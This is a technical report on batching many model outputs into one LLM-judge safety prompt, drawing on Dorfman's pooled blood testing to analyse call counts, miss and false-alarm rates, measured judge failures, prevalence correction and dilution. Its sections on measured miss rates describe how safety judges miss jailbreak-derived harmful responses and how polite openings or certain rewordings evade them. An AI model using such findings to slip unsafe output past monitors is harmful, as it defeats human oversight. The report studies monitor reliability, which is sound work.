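# Pooled judging of model outputs: miss rates, context dilution and batch size

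## Group testing and the batching of judge calls

Group testing finds a few defective items in a large collection by testing several of them together. A laboratory that screens blood can mix samples from many people and test the mixture once, and if the result is negative, everyone in the mixture is clear. Developers who check the text that language models produce may be able to save calls in a similar way, by placing many outputs in one prompt and asking a second language model, the judge, which of them break a rule. Eighty years of research on blood tests covers how large to make the group, how many cases are missed and how much a repeat test helps, and developers might be able to apply those results to judge calls.

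Suppose that 100 of 100,000 outputs are unsafe, meaning that they break the rule in question. When the judge sees outputs one at a time, it misses 10% of the unsafe ones and falsely flags 1% of the safe ones. Its instructions are 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and providers bill by), and each output is 500. Judging every output separately takes 100,000 calls and 250 million input tokens, of which 200 million are repeated copies of the instructions. On average, the judge catches 90 unsafe outputs, misses 10, and raises 999 false alarms. Putting 32 outputs in each call, under one copy of the instructions, would reduce the number of calls to 3,125. The open questions are whether the judge would still miss 10 unsafe outputs on average, and how much further passes over the same outputs could reduce the misses.

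Two words need keeping apart. A pool is several physical samples, mixed and tested once. A batch is several model outputs in one judge prompt. The symbols are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of outputs, or of blood samples | 100,000 |
| p | prevalence: the share of unsafe outputs among all outputs | 0.001 |
| k | number of outputs in a batch, or of samples in a pool | varies |
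| m(k) | miss rate at batch size k: the share of truly unsafe outputs that the judge passes as safe | m(1) = 0.10 |
| f(k) | false-alarm rate at batch size k: the share of safe outputs that the judge flags | f(1) = 0.01 |
| S | tokens of instructions in each call | 2,000 |
| L | tokens per output | 500 |
| r | number of passes over the same outputs | 1 at first |

### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to decide whether an output breaks a stated rule. More broadly, the term also covers models that give scores, rankings or preferences. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge as a function of "one or more input samples" and an evaluation context, so the general definition allows several outputs per call. LLM judges are attractive because of their low price. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated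 Judgment Systems* (2026), human experts remain the gold standard for assessing model outputs but are too slow and expensive to use at volume.

A narrower definition is enough for safety checks. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a text and a safety policy and returns either SAFE or UNSAFE. The judge first identifies what kind of harm the text touches on, if any, and how severe it is, then applies the policy to that assessment. Under the paper's policy, a sentence stating that women have historically faced discrimination belongs to the category "violence and hate", but the right answer is SAFE because the sentence is neutral information and its severity is low. The judge has to interpret the text to reach such a verdict, and it also processes everything else in the prompt, which has no equivalent in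 an assay for a blood antigen.

*Content moderation*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, gives a working version. Its basic prompt contains one message and a list of unsafe categories. The model answers in JSON, a structured text format, with a true-or-false field for whether the message breaks the rules, a list of the categories it violates, and an optional explanation. Only the true-or-false field is needed to count misses and false alarms.

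### Dorfman's procedure

During the Second World War, the US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System screened every draftee for syphilis with a separate laboratory test. Dorfman (1943), in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, proposed testing pools instead, each a mixture of serum from several men. A negative result clears every man in the pool. After a positive result, the laboratory tests each man separately, using the serum left in his individual sample.

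Dorfman needed to find every infected man, so he could not use the usual method of industrial inspection, which is to examine a random sample and reject the whole lot if the sample contains too many defects. Someone who wants to find all 100 unsafe outputs in the collection has the same problem. A random sample of 1,000 outputs would help to estimate p, but it would contain only one of the 100 on average.

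The cost is easy to derive. Each pool of k samples takes one test, which is 1/k of a test per sample. If each sample is positive with probability p, independently of the rest, then all k are negative with probability (1 − p)^k. The pool is therefore positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and in that case every member needs one more test. The expected number of tests per sample is

C(k) = 1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k.

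Testing samples individually takes one test each, so pooling saves tests whenever (1 − p)^k is larger than 1/k. No pool size k meets that condition once the prevalence p exceeds about 0.307. *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) adds that a pool of two is not the best choice at any prevalence. In Dorfman's table, the saving falls from 80% of tests at a prevalence of 1% to 41% at 10% and 1% at 30%.

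Larger pools spread the first test over more samples, but they are also more likely to come out positive and then need k retests. When kp is small, 1 − (1 − p)^k is close to kp, so that

C(k) ≈ 1/k + kp.

The derivative, −1/k² + p, is zero at k = 1/√p. At this k, both terms equal √p, so half of the tests go to pools and half to retests, and the total is 2√p. *Conservative two-stage group testing in the linear regime* (2020) proves that the exact optimum approaches this value as p goes to zero.

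At a prevalence of 1%, the approximation gives a pool of 10. The exact formula has its minimum at k = 11, with 0.0909 + 0.1047 = 0.196 tests per sample, because the true retest term grows a little more slowly than kp. Dorfman's table also gives groups of 11, which need 20% as many tests as single testing. The choice between 10 and 11 hardly matters, since both need 0.196 tests per sample to three decimals.

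The running example has a prevalence of 0.1%. Here 1/√p is 31.6, and the best whole number is k = 32, which requires 0.0313 + 0.0315 = 0.063 tests per sample. A laboratory with 100,000 samples would run 3,125 pooled tests, find about 98 positive pools, and test their roughly 3,150 members individually, for a total of about 6,280 tests. The minimum is shallow, since pools of 16 or 64 would require about 0.078 tests per sample, roughly a quarter more. A laboratory that misjudges the prevalence by a factor of four would therefore still avoid most of the tests that individual testing requires.

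Some schemes need fewer tests than Dorfman's two stages. *A strategy for finding people infected with SARS-CoV-2* (2020) describes one that adds further rounds of overlapping pools. At the same prevalence of 0.1%, it starts from groups of 350 and needs 0.018 tests per person, less than a third of what Dorfman's scheme needs, but it requires a more sensitive test that can detect one positive sample among 350. Choosing the pool size became a practical problem again in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Optimization of Screening Strategies for COVID-19* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies of screening strategies, 19 of which dealt with this choice.

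### What the formula assumes

C(k) counts tests, and a count of tests measures cost only if a test on a pool of 32 costs as much as a test on one sample. In a laboratory this is roughly true, because the analysis is the expensive part and the laboratory performs it once per pool. Dorfman put the requirement more loosely, as the second of two conditions for using the method at all: an observation on a group has to be easier or cheaper to get than separate observations on its members. (His other condition was a low prevalence.)

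The formula also assumes that the test never errs, so a pool with an infected sample always tests positive and a clean pool never does. Dorfman acknowledged that no inspection of a large population finds every defective unit, because machines, chemicals and above all people make mistakes, but he left errors out of the rest of the paper. *The Optimality of a Nested Generalized Pairwise Group Testing Procedure* (2025) classifies his model as "probabilistic, error-free, and adaptive", where adaptive means that the results of early tests decide which tests come later. For a judge that misses one unsafe output in ten, the model must include errors, because they change the number of missed cases as well as the cost.

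The derivation also assumes independence, at the step (1 − p)^k. *A Compressed Sensing Approach to Pooled RT-PCR Testing for COVID-19 Detection* (2020) states the assumption that each sample is positive with probability p regardless of the others. Unsafe outputs could easily violate this, for instance when one user finds a phrasing that gets around a model's safeguards and repeats it. Suppose the 100 unsafe outputs arrive in ten unbroken runs of ten, and groups of 32 are filled in order of arrival. By a simple count made here for illustration, about 13 groups would contain an unsafe output instead of 98, which would reduce the number of retests from 3,150 to about 410. Assigning outputs to groups at random would break up the runs and bring the number of retests back to what the formula predicts.

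That is independence of the items. Blood testing also involves a second kind of independence, which can go unstated because the laboratory retests each man's sample in its own tube, where other men's blood cannot affect the result. It needs to be stated for outputs in a shared prompt, where one output could affect the judgment of another.

Last, a pooled test returns only one bit, which records whether the antigen is present. Because the samples are mixed, a positive result doesn't show whose blood carried the antigen. The second stage of Dorfman's procedure is there to find out.

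### Three ways to judge a batch

A prompt keeps the outputs separate and legible, each under its own number, so the developer can choose what to ask about them. Suppose a batch holds 32 outputs and number 17 is unsafe.

If the prompt asks only whether the batch contains any unsafe output, the judge gives a batch-level verdict of yes or no. A correct judge answers yes if at least one output is unsafe, but someone still has to find out which outputs are unsafe.

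The prompt can instead ask for a list of flagged outputs, and the correct answer is then "17". Anthropic recommends this form for moderation that need not happen in real time. The batch prompt in its guide wraps each message in a numbered tag and asks for an object that lists the violations by number. Anthropic warns that larger batches cost less but may slightly reduce quality. The judge writes nothing about an output that it passes, so an output that it considered and found safe looks the same as one that it skipped.

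Alternatively, the prompt can ask for a verdict on each output, such as 32 answers of which one is UNSAFE. The general technique goes back to *Batch Prompting* (Cheng, Kasai and Yu, 2023), which applied it to question answering, arithmetic and language-understanding tasks. The model receives k numbered questions per prompt and returns answers with matching numbers, which reduces N calls to N/k. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the same format for judging, with the model returning one JSON object that contains every item's identifier and grade. This format at least makes a missing answer visible, so software can resubmit that output.

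Only the batch-level verdict resembles a pooled test. It returns one bit, and a positive answer calls for a second stage, as in Dorfman's blood tests. Group testing was used in image moderation before anyone tried it with prompts. In *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, Liang and Zou (2020) modified a neural network to check a group of images in one forward pass (one run through the network), ruled out the groups that tested negative, and retested the members of the others. With groups of up to 16 images, they cut computation by more than 73% and detected inappropriate images better than before. According to *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the field, the pooling step averaged the images' pixels or aggregated the features that the network computes from them, which is a fairly literal counterpart of mixing blood. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier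 Detection for Image Moderation* (2023) also applies Dorfman's scheme, using one network to test pools for off-topic images and another to test the single images in a positive pool. An LLM judge with 32 texts in its prompt receives them unblended, so its batch-level verdict is like a pooled test in the form of the answer but much less so in how the answer is produced.

The number of calls needed depends on the form of the judge's answer. I derived the figures here from the definitions above, not from a published result. A list or a set of item-level verdicts already identifies the suspect outputs, so the retest term 1 − (1 − p)^k drops out and the number of calls per output is 1/k. At k = 32 that means 3,125 calls, compared with about 6,280 for batch-level verdicts from an error-free judge. A developer may still want to recheck flagged outputs to weed out false alarms, but that is a separate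 step that requires a different number of calls.

1/k has no minimum and keeps falling as k grows, until the context window, the amount of text that the model can take in at once, is full. The optimum at 1/√p came from balancing pooled tests against retests, but the two forms of judging that developers mostly use have no retests. If a best batch size exists for them, it has to come from something else, such as the cost of each output's tokens or a miss rate that rises with k.

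Asking for 32 verdicts also does not make them 32 separate measurements. Xie and Alanwar call a judge separable if its verdict on an item stays the same regardless of the other items in the prompt and the item's position. The usual architecture does not enforce this. The model writes its verdicts in order, and the probability of each depends on all the texts in the prompt and all the earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar point out that when the model grades the twelfth of 25 items, its context already contains the other 24 items and its first eleven verdicts. How much this affects the verdicts is an empirical question.

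### Batches that share only a server

"Batch" also has another, comparatively harmless meaning in this field. Companies that run language models process many users' requests together to use the hardware better. *CoRun* (2026) describes the common method, continuous batching, in which the model produces one token for every active request in each step, and the server removes finished requests and admits new ones between steps. The requests share a processor, but no request's text becomes part of another's context.

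Providers also sell batch processing as a product. Anthropic's *Batch processing* describes a service that accepts up to 100,000 requests together, typically returns results in less than an hour, and charges half the standard price. The service handles each request independently. Submitting the running example this way, with one output per request, therefore gives single-output judgments at a discount, and neither Dorfman's formula nor the problem of having other outputs in the prompt applies.

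A model can respond differently to the same request depending on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an explainer from an AI company, traces this to rounding. Computers round when they add numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on how many requests run together. No information leaks from one request to another. In a test in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), running a prompt alone instead of in a server batch of 50 changed the model's most likely next token for 1.0% of prompts. A judge may therefore give different verdicts on a borderline output on different days, even when it sees that output alone. Experiments that put several outputs in one prompt have to subtract this background noise before attributing changes in verdicts to the other outputs.

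From here on, a batch is always several outputs in one judge prompt. The table sets Dorfman's four assumptions against such a call.

| Assumption in Dorfman's formula | Respect in which a judge call may differ |
|---|---|
| A test costs the same whatever the pool size | The judge reads every output in full: a call with 32 outputs takes in 18,000 tokens, a call with one output 2,500 |
| A test never errs | The judge misses unsafe outputs and flags safe ones even when it sees them singly, and both rates may change with k |
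| Items are independent | Unsafe outputs may arrive in clusters, and the verdict on one output may depend on the other outputs, their order and the verdicts already written |
| A pool returns one bit | Only a batch-level verdict does; a list or a set of item-level verdicts also names the suspect outputs |

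## Miss rates and the expected number of missed outputs

Dorfman's formula assumes a test that never errs, but a judge can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is its error rate on truly unsafe outputs, and the false-alarm rate is its error rate on truly safe ones.

When the judge in the running example sees outputs one at a time, the expected counts are these:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
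|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The expected number of misses is N × p × m(1), so the 10 in the table is an average. If the judge missed each unsafe output with 10% probability, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be 3, so a run with 6 or 14 misses would not be unusual.

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or about 8%, are correct, mostly because there are so many safe outputs to flag by mistake. At a prevalence of 10%, the same judge would catch 9,000 unsafe outputs and raise 900 false alarms, so 91% of its flags would be correct. Its miss rate and false-alarm rate would not change, because the first is measured only on unsafe outputs and the second only on safe ones.

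Names for these rates vary. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, calls the miss rate the "false-safe rate". The benchmark's designers tried to keep it low because well-trained models rarely produce violations, and the evaluator has to catch the few that occur. Others write "false negative rate", but they may not divide by the number of unsafe responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and describes it as one missed violation in ten, but the 9.6% is 26 misses out of all 270 responses, including safe ones. The paper also reports 10 false alarms and a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 94.4%, which together imply that about 195 responses were unsafe and that the miss rate was about 13%.

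### Why accuracy hides misses

The judge in the example gives the right verdict on 98,991 of 100,000 outputs, an accuracy of 99.0%. A program that passes every output without reading it would have a higher accuracy, 99.9%, because it would be right on the 99,900 safe outputs, even though it would miss all 100 unsafe ones.

Real judges can also have high accuracy while missing most unsafe responses. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, tested seven models that specialise in flagging harmful content. The models judged responses to Chinese questions, most of them reworded to get around safeguards. Of the 35,043 responses to reworded questions that had a clear reference label, 7,040 were unsafe, so passing every response would have been 79.9% accurate. WildGuard, one of the seven, was 82.1% accurate but missed 77% of the unsafe responses.

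High agreement between two judges can mislead in the same way. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o judged the same 250 responses and agreed on 95.2% of them. One flagged 21 responses and the other 19, so they flagged only 14 in common, and each passed between a quarter and a third of the responses the other flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67.

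*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 1 − m − f in this report's notation. J is 0 for random guessing and 0.89 for the judge in the running example. As part of its argument, the paper compares two judges on 1,000 items, 83 of them violations. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while judge B missed 36 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

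J suits Collot and colleagues' purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave, but it is less clearly suited to finding individual unsafe outputs. In the running example, judge A would catch about 19 more of the 100 unsafe outputs than judge B, but would also raise roughly 7,000 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a missed output does and who has to read the flags, so a single index is not enough to decide.

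### What a second stage costs

If tests can err, Dorfman's second stage gives each infected man another chance to be missed. The laboratory reports him only if both his pool and his own sample test positive. If each stage has sensitivity s and the errors are independent, the laboratory reports him with probability s × s.

Pikovski and Bentele (2020), in *Pooling of coronavirus tests under unknown prevalence*, derive this rule on the assumption that mixing samples does not weaken the test. At a sensitivity of 0.9, the product is 0.81. Out of 100 infected people, the pooled test misses 10 and the retest misses 9 of the remaining 90, so the laboratory misses 19 people even without dilution, compared with 10 if it tested each person once individually. They make this assumption for pools of up to five, a size at which laboratory studies had found no dilution errors, but a pool of 32 might well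 miss more.

False alarms, by contrast, become much rarer, because a healthy person is flagged only if their pool tests positive and their retest is a false alarm.

A judge that returns item-level verdicts has no second stage, so it needs to detect each unsafe output only once. The expected number of misses is N × p × m(k), which is still 10 at k = 32 if the miss rate stays at 10% in a batch of that size. That assumption is doubtful, since the other 31 outputs may dilute the judge's attention. If the developer then confirms flags with a second call, the detection rates of the two calls multiply. Suppose the second call rechecks each of the 1,089 flagged outputs singly and only a repeated flag counts. Of the 90 unsafe outputs among them, 81 are flagged again, so the procedure again misses 19 in total.

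The table compares four procedures. The numbers were calculated for this report rather than taken from published results, assuming that batching leaves both error rates unchanged, that the batch-level verdict falsely flags a clean batch 1% of the time, and that errors at the two stages are independent.

| Procedure | Calls | Unsafe outputs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output per call | 100,000 | 10 | 999 |
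| Item-level verdicts, k = 32 | 3,125 | 10 | 999 |
| Item-level verdicts, k = 32, then a single recheck of each flag | 4,214 | 19 | 10 |
| Batch-level verdicts, k = 32, then single judging of every output in a flagged batch | about 6,930 | 19 | 37 |

Confirmation removes 989 false alarms and loses 9 unsafe outputs. That may be worthwhile for a developer who sends every flag to a human reviewer, but one who wants to catch all 100 unsafe outputs should probably skip confirmation. If the same judge confirms its own flags, it will probably repeat some of its errors, and confirmation will then remove fewer false alarms and lose fewer unsafe outputs than the table shows.

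### Measured miss rates

Published miss rates for single outputs range from about 1% to 77%. The studies used different judges, but they also differed in which responses the judges saw and how the samples were drawn.

The lowest miss rates come from *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that store information from earlier tasks. It compared verdicts by Claude Sonnet 3.5 with human labels on 855 pairs of responses, one written without stored memories and one with them. Among the responses written without memories, the judge missed 4 of 83 unsafe ones and flagged 35 of 772 safe ones. Among those written with memories, it missed 2 of 177 unsafe ones and flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. These miss rates are uncertain because there were few unsafe responses. A 95% confidence interval around 4 in 83 runs from about 2% to 12%, or from 2 to 12 missed outputs in the running example.

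*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. Compared with human labels, its ensemble of LLM judges passed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The false-alarm rate cannot be that high across the whole benchmark. The ensemble flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, so it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all responses, but the reported unsafe rates are 11.1% for ordinary prompts and 18.7% for jailbreaks. The most likely explanation is that the responses with human labels were harder to judge than the rest.

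Yang and colleagues found much higher miss rates, between 36% and 77%. This is probably partly because most of the questions were adversarial, the judges were small specialised models, and the reference labels followed a company's internal policy that the judges had not been trained on. In addition, three strong language models labelled each response, a fourth settled disagreements, and experts then checked only between 20% and 80% of the cases, with more checks where the models had disagreed.

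| Source | Judge | Responses | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 855 without stored memories | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 855 with stored memories | 1.1% | 16.5% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | One automated judge | 270, labelled by two experts | about 13% | about 13% |
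| Maple and colleagues | Ensemble of LLM judges | Benchmark responses with human labels | 16.4% | 37.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | YuFeng-XGuard | About 35,000, adversarial, Chinese | 36.5% | 12.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | The same | 56.9% | 8.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | WildGuard | The same | 76.9% | 3.1% |

Part of the spread comes from where each judge sets its cut-off between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard, another of the seven, has a third answer for disputed cases. Its miss rate is 54.6% and its false-alarm rate 6.8% if that answer counts as safe, compared with 39.8% and 14.9% if it counts as unsafe. The cut-off cannot explain all of the spread, because PolyGuard missed 56.5% of unsafe responses and flagged 68.9% of safe ones, which means it flagged safe responses more often than unsafe ones.

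*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) illustrates how the choice of sample can change the estimated miss rate. Two of its authors labelled 200 responses, of which GPT-4o-mini had flagged 100 and passed 100. The judge agreed with them on 93%, and 13 of the 14 errors were missed unsafe responses. The sample contained 112 unsafe responses, so the miss rate within it was 11.6%. But because the sample was half flagged by design, it measures only how often responses in each group were unsafe, which was 13% for passed responses and 99% for flagged ones. If the judge had flagged 10% of all responses, those percentages would imply a miss rate of about 54%.

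The running example's 10% miss rate is therefore plausible for a general-purpose judge on fairly ordinary text, but optimistic for adversarial text. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5 are old models, and newer ones may well miss less.

### Harm category, language and wording

A judge's consistency can vary with the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same responses in English and translated into five other languages. They measured how consistent each judge's verdicts were across languages using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. On whether a response was safe, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for violence and related harms. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, and for automated decisions about people, it ranged from 0.09 to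 0.58 for five judges. The sixth, GPT-4o-mini, gave every response the same verdict, which leaves alpha undefined.

These figures measure consistency, and without reference labels the study cannot give a miss rate. Still, if the translation is faithful, a judge that changes its verdict when only the language changes must be wrong in one of the two languages.

The language of a response does not always have much effect on how well a judge agrees with humans. Zhou and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human annotator on 185 responses and found a kappa of 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for text that mixed the two. The harms were mostly blatant, such as physical harm and fraud, and the judge was a stronger model than most judges in the other studies.

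Wording that has nothing to do with safety can also change a judge's verdict. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges two copies of the same text, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, while Command R Plus showed almost no preference and Command R tended to prefer the other copy. When the two texts came from different models, as they would in normal use, adding an apology shifted the results by at most 15 points. The judges compared pairs, so the experiment doesn't measure a miss rate, but it suggests that an unsafe output with a polite opening could be easier to miss.

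Some unsafe outputs escape every judge. Yang and colleagues tested 21 ways of altering a question, and two of them produced responses whose harmful content is hard to recognise on the surface. Each of the seven judges missed at least 73% of the unsafe responses in both groups. Together, the two groups made up about a quarter of all unsafe responses to altered questions, which explains much of the high averages in the table.

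### Human labels and unequal difficulty

All these rates use a human label, or something close to one, as the ground truth, but people also disagree with each other. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69, barely higher than the 0.67 between the two language models in Zhou and colleagues' check.

Some apparent misses are disagreements about the rule. One request in Yang and colleagues' benchmark was to translate a sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and talk of its dangers scaremongering. Their policy treats a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe, but YuFeng-XGuard judged it safe. That verdict would be correct under a policy that allows translation. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by flagging most of the advice in regulated fields, explaining that a language model should not be giving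 it. A more precise rule might resolve that disagreement, but more careful reading would not.

Ordinary labelling mistakes distort the measured miss rate more when violations are rare. Suppose annotators labelled all 100,000 outputs in the running example, recognised all 100 unsafe ones, and mislabelled 1% of the safe ones as unsafe. They would mark 1,099 outputs unsafe, 999 of them wrongly. If the judge's errors were unrelated to theirs, it would correctly pass about 989 of those 999, and its apparent miss rate would rise from 10% to 91%. In a sample of 100 unsafe and 100 safe outputs, the same annotators would mislabel one output, and the apparent miss rate would be 11%. This is a good reason to enrich a test sample with unsafe outputs. But someone has to find those outputs first, and if a judge finds them, the sample leaves out whatever that judge misses.

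*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of judges on adversarial attacks, cannot show how many unsafe responses its initial judge missed, because its 6,642 human labels cover only responses that this judge had already flagged. On a balanced subset, four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance. That result is alarming, but it applies only to responses that look harmful.

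The audit also found that samples that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for the others. Judges that were right on just over half of the samples were right on only about 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. A miss rate is therefore an average over outputs of very different difficulty. The 10% in the running example could mean that the judge has a 10% chance of missing each of the 100 unsafe outputs, or that it has a 2% chance of missing each of 90 easy ones and an 82% chance of missing each of 10 hard ones. The expected number of misses is 10 in both cases.

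The two cases give different results when the mix of outputs changes. If 30 of the 100 unsafe outputs were hard, instead of 10, the expected number of misses would rise to 26 with the same judge. The results also differ when the judge reviews the outputs again, because further passes help much less with outputs that it nearly always misses.

### Correcting an observed rate

Judges' verdicts often serve to estimate how common unsafe outputs are. The share that a judge flags, written y, is a biased estimate of the prevalence p, since it includes false alarms and leaves out misses:

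y = (1 − m)p + f(1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (y − f) / (1 − m − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and estimates the two error rates from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. In the running example, the judge flags 1.089% of outputs, nearly eleven times the true prevalence. The correction gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true prevalence.

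Lee and colleagues show that the correction, unlike several rival methods, stays unbiased even when the calibration set and the collection of interest contain different shares of unsafe outputs, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. That condition is easy to break. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 flagged 287 of the 855 responses written with stored memories, or 33.6%, while human labels put the unsafe share at 20.7%. Correcting the 33.6% with the error rates measured on responses without memories yields 32.0%, almost no improvement, because the false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% without memories to 16.5% with them.

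*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this problem for comparisons between models. The correction divides by Youden's J, so a weak judge magnifies calibration errors. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, one judge had a J of 0.38 for answers by one model and 0.09 for answers by another. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

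When violations are rare, the correction is also very sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate, even if J is high. In the running example, it subtracts 1% from 1.089%. An estimate of 0.9% instead of 1% would more than double the corrected prevalence, to 0.21%, and an estimate of 1.1% would make it negative. Even with 10,000 labelled safe outputs in the calibration set, the standard error of the corrected prevalence would be at least 0.11 percentage points, more than the prevalence itself. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the prevalence would take about 1.25 million labelled safe outputs, over twelve times the whole collection.

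Having people read the 1,089 flagged outputs would take far less work. They would find 90 truly unsafe outputs, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the correct total of 100. This calculation depends on the miss rate but not on the false-alarm rate. Measuring the miss rate requires unsafe outputs that the judge did not help select.

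## Dilution in a pool and in a prompt

The running example has so far assumed that the judge misses 10% of unsafe outputs at every batch size. This may not hold, because in pooled blood tests a positive sample is harder to detect in a large pool than by itself. Laboratories have measured this effect, and a simple formula describes it. The results for judges are less regular. Some judges keep a steady miss rate up to hundreds of items per prompt, some suddenly miss half of what they should find, and a few do better with batches than with one item at a time.

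### One part in k

If one sample in a pool of k is positive, mixing reduces its virus concentration to 1/k of the original. PCR (polymerase chain reaction), the usual laboratory test for COVID-19, makes this dilution easy to measure. It copies the virus's genetic material in cycles, roughly doubling the amount each time, until there is enough to detect. A sample with half as much virus therefore needs one more cycle. Mixing a positive sample with seven negative ones reduces its concentration to an eighth, so it should need three more cycles (2 × 2 × 2 = 8).

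Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling*, checked this on hospital samples in Jerusalem. Their laboratory used Dorfman's procedure with pools of eight or five. In 902 pools of eight with a single positive sample, the pool needed 2.9 more cycles than the sample did alone. The test works up to about 40 cycles, so a sample that needs more than 37 cycles alone should be too weak to find in a pool of eight.

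The laboratory nevertheless found many samples that weak. They had typically shared a pool with a strongly positive sample, which made the pool positive and sent all its members to an individual retest. This happened often because relatives and roommates tended to end up in the same pool. When a judge gives a verdict on each item, a blatant output in the batch doesn't lead to a retest of a subtle one unless the developer rechecks every batch that contains a flagged output.

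To see what pooling missed, the laboratory also retested 1,109 samples from negative pools and found one positive. By this report's rough calculation, the same rate across all of the about 119,000 samples in negative pools would mean 108 missed infections, compared with the 2,929 the laboratory found. Pooling would then have missed about 3.6% of all infections, but this estimate rests on one positive sample and could be several times too high or too low.

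Larger pools miss more positive specimens. *Assessing the dilution effect of specimen pooling* (2021) modelled 100 specimens on the viral loads of a laboratory's first 838 positive specimens, then tested them at dilutions of 1:5, 1:10 and 1:50. Tsirtsis, De and colleagues (2022), in *Pooled testing of traced contacts under superspreading dynamics*, give the resulting sensitivities as 99% undiluted, 93% in a pool of 5, 91% in a pool of 10 and 81% in a pool of 50.

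A 50-fold dilution causes so few misses because most infected people carry far more virus than the test needs, and the misses are mainly among those who carry little. Nguyen, Aprahamian and colleagues (2019), in *A methodology for deriving the sensitivity of pooled testing*, modelled an HIV test and found that it detects 99.98% of infected samples singly and 99.26% in a pool of 16 with no other infected sample. A second infected sample in the pool raises the modelled sensitivity above 99.99%. But they calibrated the model with a measurement on people in the first days of infection, when there is still little virus in the blood. In that group, a 16-fold dilution reduced detection to 88%. *A robust pooled testing approach to expand COVID-19 screening capacity* cites an experiment in which PCR found the infected specimen in nine of ten pools of 32, and similarly notes that dilution matters most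 for people sampled very early or very late in their infection.

Laboratories can sometimes avoid the loss. *A novel strategy to avoid sensitivity loss in pooled testing* describes adjusting how much sample goes into the extraction step and how much liquid comes out. With the right volumes, a single positive sample in a pool of ten took about as many cycles to detect as it did alone.

### A formula for the loss

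Tsirtsis and colleagues describe dilution with a model from Burns and Mauro (1987), in *Group testing with test error as a function of concentration*. The probability that a pool with at least one positive sample tests positive is

P(positive) = 1 − Sp + (Se + Sp − 1)(s/k)^d.

Here k is the pool size and s is the number of positive samples in the pool. Se is the test's sensitivity for an undiluted sample, and Sp is its specificity. The exponent d lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly dilution weakens the test. In the notation used for judges, 1 − Sp is the false-alarm rate and Se + Sp − 1 is Youden's J.

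The formula gives Se if every sample in the pool is positive, because s/k is then 1, or if d is 0, whatever the pool size. Otherwise, the probability falls towards 1 − Sp as s/k shrinks, because a trace too thin to detect can test positive only by mistake. The false-alarm rate for clean pools doesn't depend on k, because they contain nothing to dilute.

Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted the formula to the sensitivities above, assuming a specificity of 99%, and obtained d = 0.0455. With this value, the formula gives sensitivities of 92%, 89% and 83% at pool sizes of 5, 10 and 50, within about two points of the measurements.

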